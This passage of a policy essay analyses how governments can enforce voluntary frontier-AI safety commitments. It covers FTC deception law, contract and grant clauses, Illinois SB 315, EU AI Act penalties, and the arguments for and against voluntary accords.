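| Statutory penalty | A breach of a legal duty | The authority that enforces the law | Fines and orders |

Publicity works best when the company can fix the problem quickly. Google published its missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after critics complained, but a company cannot build a secure data centre in a few weeks, even under public pressure. Public attention is also limited. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, so the press might not cover one more late notice.

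Ending the partnership can hurt the government more than the company. A ministry that cancels an MOU because it received one model late may lose access to the next model altogether. It could instead suspend something the company values, such as joint announcements with ministers, and keep the testing going.

Contracts give a government more leverage, but the MOUs make that leverage hard to use. If a British department rejected a bid from Google DeepMind because the company had missed a promise in its MOU, the department would seem to break the MOU's terms on procurement. For a safety duty to affect a contract, the buyer has to write it into the contract.

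### When a pledge becomes a deceptive statement

American law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. No company has to promise an audit, but if a company tells the public it has promised one and then doesn't carry it out, it may mislead customers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, applied this reasoning to the 2023 White House commitments and called them enforceable by the FTC. The same reasoning extends to the White House Accord of September 2026.

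According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision.

The Accord probably meets the first part, because its signatories wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", which is a claim about their own conduct. Materiality is harder to show. A hospital choosing between two models may care whether an outsider has audited them, while a student using a chatbot for homework may never have heard of the Accord. The case is easier if a company repeats the pledge in its advertising.

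The type of failure matters too. The examples below are invented, and the assessments are rough.

| What the company does | Case for deception |
|---|---|
| Says it has hired an auditor when it has not | Strong, because the statement is false |
| Keeps advertising a promise it has abandoned | Fairly strong |
| Plans to hire an auditor by 31 December but does so in February | Weak, if the plan was sincere |
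| Announces that it is withdrawing the promise | Weak, except perhaps for customers who had already relied on it |
| Breaks a confidential promise to a ministry | Very weak, because no customer heard it |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor. The deadline makes it easier to prove that a company has broken this commitment, because without it a company with no auditor could say that it was still looking.

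### What an FTC order can achieve

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The usual remedy is an order not to deceive again, and the FTC can seek money if the company breaks that order. The business data company Dun & Bradstreet agreed to pay $5.7 million over an alleged breach of a 2022 order, according to Law360.

Enforcement can take years, as it did with Twitter. In 2011 the FTC found that the company had misrepresented how well it protected users' information, according to Senator Markey's office. Eleven years later, in 2022, Twitter came under a second order and agreed to pay $150 million. That order also requires regular independent audits and lets the FTC monitor the platform until 2042, according to *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*.

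Kelley Drye is therefore right that a voluntary pledge carries legal risk, but calling the pledge "enforceable" overstates what legal action usually achieves. Suppose a signatory falsely claims to have an auditor. A basic order would ban the claim, and the company could comply by deleting the sentence from its website, without hiring an auditor. A settlement like Twitter's could impose audits, but only after an investigation and a negotiation, by which time the model might be several years out of date.

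The FTC can also undo its orders. In December 2025 its two commissioners voted to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because they thought it conflicted with the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Mintz (2026). The agency is also less independent than when it first acted against Twitter. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove commissioners at will, as The Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a federal appeals court held that deceptive-advertising claims belong in the federal courts rather than before the agency's own judges.

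An FTC case over the Accord would be politically awkward because the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force whose members agreed the December deadlines with the companies. But he has shown little sign of favouring the companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubts the sincerity of those that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law.

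The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over recent safety incidents. On 14 October it sent each company a demand for information more than 50 pages long, covering incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. A case about false safety claims would fit the agency's current approach, since it has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

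States can act without the FTC. On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These suits do not concern the Accord, but they also rely on the difference between a company's public claims and its product. Many state laws allow fines for a first violation, which makes them more of a threat than an FTC order. Britain's competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without needing an earlier order.

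A listed company that misleads shareholders about its safeguards may have to compensate them for their losses. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it warned that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Infobae reported.

Deception law has the unwelcome side effect of giving companies a reason to promise less, because a company that makes no commitment cannot be penalized for breaking one. If regulators punish only companies that made detailed pledges, lawyers will advise their clients to write vaguer ones.

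### Turning a promise into a duty

A government that wants a developer to do what it promised, and not just make honest statements about it, needs a binding duty. A contract, a condition of funding or a law can require an outside audit of safety controls, which is one of the four layers in the Accord. The numbers in the two clauses below are placeholders.

A contract term suits a government that buys the company's products:

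> An independent auditor will assess the supplier's safety controls every year, and the supplier will give the department the signed report by 31 March. The department will reduce its payments by 5% for each month or part of a month that the report is late. If the report is more than 90 days late, the department may end the contract at no cost.

A deduction may be too small to make a company keep its commitment. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of the most basic outside audit at $300,000 to $600,000. On a contract worth $10 million a year, a single 5% deduction would be $500,000, and a company might save money by paying it and skipping the audit. If the 5% applied to each monthly payment, each deduction would be only about $42,000. The drafter should therefore state that each deduction is 5% of the annual price. The deduction must also stay in proportion to what the department stands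 to lose, because English courts may refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a punishment.

Without an agreed deduction, the department would have to prove its loss in court, which is difficult when a developer has missed a safety audit but nothing has gone wrong yet. The right to leave the agreement may be worth more to the department than compensation.

A funding condition suits a government that pays for a data centre or a research programme:

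> The department will pay the last 20% of the grant when it receives the auditor's signed report. The company will repay one-fifth of the grant for each of the following five years in which it does not arrange an audit.

The company has a reason to finish the first audit because the government still holds the money. In later years, enforcement depends on the government reclaiming money it has already paid, which is slower and may mean going to court. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 uses a similar condition for chip factories, requiring companies that take subsidies to limit their expansion in China for ten years or risk having to repay them.

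A government can also attach conditions to an approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks and negotiates agreements to reduce them. By law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team negotiated them. The writer says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement. Both words appear in the Accord. CFIUS can insist on firm wording because the companies need its approval, but a government without that power has to offer them something else.

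### Illinois and the European Union

Only a law binds companies that want neither a contract nor a grant. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An independent auditor | The European Commission |
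| When | Every year from 2028 | When the Commission decides to investigate |
| Strength | The company cannot avoid a regular check | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order changes or a withdrawal from the market |
| Weakness | No required audit before 2028 | A company may go years without an evaluation |

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the company intentionally or negligently broke the rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, its annual turnover would be $32.58 billion and the maximum fine about $977 million, more than six times what Twitter paid.

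A fine this large still deters only if the company expects someone to find the breach. Suppose that neglecting security saves a company $50 million a year and the Commission would impose the full fine. Neglect then costs the company more than it saves, on average, only if the chance of a fine is above:

$50 million ÷ $977 million ≈ 5%

The European penalty is a large fine, and the Illinois audit makes violations more likely to be detected. A government writing a new law would benefit from including both, since developers can easily ignore an annual audit that carries no penalty, and without regular checks the government relies on luck or a whistleblower to learn of a violation.

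Voluntary promises can also work alongside a law. Companies can show how they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. *The Week in AI Governance*, a commentary by thezvi that welcomed the code for adding a means of enforcement, reports that Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Because the legal duties come from the Act, Meta still has to meet them in some other way.

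### The case for voluntary agreements

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, a supporter of the Accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions open.

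Governments can sign agreements with developers faster than they can legislate, but delivery can be slow. The Accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signatures, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and waited more than five years for its powers over general-purpose models. Seventeen months after companies made the 2023 White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what was promised, though the early American testing agreements produced results faster.

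Voluntary agreements still provide access that laws do not. UK AISI tests models before release under arrangements that no British statute requires. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the AI Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. Governments that want access months before then generally need the developer's agreement.

Flexible commitments are easy to update but also easy to abandon. CAISI could renegotiate its 2024 agreements without asking Congress, but Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause just as easily. A drafter can keep most of the benefit of flexibility by letting the parties change the list of tests while requiring public notice before either side drops a duty.

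Companies sometimes restrain themselves. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). They were also asking for stricter rules, so they evidently don't regard restraint by individual companies as enough. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, said of an earlier Anthropic model that the only protection had been the company's choice not to release it broadly.

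### The case against

The best-supported criticism of these agreements is that they are vague. The Accord originally had no dates, and Australia's MOU with Anthropic leaves most of the six questions unanswered. The December deadlines improved the Accord without making it law, so vagueness is a reason to write better voluntary agreements as well as a reason to legislate.

The claim that the commitments favour large companies is harder to judge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had the Accord's four layers, and that if Congress copies them into law, the large developers will have written rules that suit them. An audit costing $600,000 would be about 0.002% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, but 3% for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. But that burden would come from a badly designed law, since a voluntary accord costs nothing to companies that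 stay out. A law could exempt small developers or pay for their audits. AI Central also notes that several signatories had publicly asked for stricter rules than they got, which makes it less likely that they designed the Accord to keep rivals out.

Critics also say that pledges delay regulation. While members of Congress were introducing bills with mandatory safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments instead, Common Dreams reported. The Accord states that turning the four layers into law "may make sense" as the technology develops, but it sets no date for deciding. Three years after the first White House commitments, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same measures, according to Crowell & Moring. That fits the critics' account, but Congress might have been just as slow without the pledges. Voluntary commitments have not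 stopped California and Illinois from passing laws.

A short, non-binding text can also start a negotiation. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the FTC, made this case for a separate White House document, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026). He compared the framework to a term sheet, the outline that companies exchange early in a complex deal. The comparison would suit the Accord better if its signatories had set a date for negotiating something firmer.

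Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The record on AI is more mixed, since companies have at least given governments real access to their models.

### When the government fails its side

Governments break commitments too, and companies have few remedies under a non-binding MOU. A company's main option is to stop cooperating, which also removes a safeguard for the public.

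A leak of weights or an attack method would do the most lasting damage. Other laws give some protection. US federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. In Britain a company can sue for breach of confidence, and a signed confidentiality deed makes the case easier to prove. Compensation would hardly make up for the loss of a frontier model, so it is better to limit what testers hold.

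A commitment to test models can fail less visibly when there isn't enough money for the tests. Showing that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time at UK AISI's long network attack could take about 30 billion tokens. At $8 per million tokens, that would cost $240,000 for one task on one model, or 2.4% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. A government that asks for notice of every model may be unable to test most of them, so the agreement should state who pays for the computing.

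Government testers can also cause harm, as UK AISI did during its cyber tests in July 2026. The developer may have supplied the model, but the institute ran the test. Unless they agree beforehand who is responsible, a victim could find each blaming the other.

One agency may also use what another learned in confidence. According to Infobae, the FTC investigation includes METR, the research group that Anthropic and OpenAI used to analyse incidents. The FTC may have good reason to ask for METR's records, but companies might share less with outside evaluators if they expect everything to reach an enforcement agency. A testing institute cannot promise immunity from the law, but it can state in its agreement with a company when it would have to pass information on.

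The clause below covers the government's main duties, again with placeholder numbers.

> The Institute will start testing within five working days of receiving access and will pay for computing beyond an agreed free amount. If it cannot test a model, it will say so in writing within two working days, and any public notice will describe the model as untested. The Institute will report any leak to the company within 24 hours. The company may then withhold the type of material affected until an independent expert confirms that the Institute has fixed the problem, but must still meet its other duties. The Institute is responsible for harm that its tests cause, unless the company gave it false information about the model.
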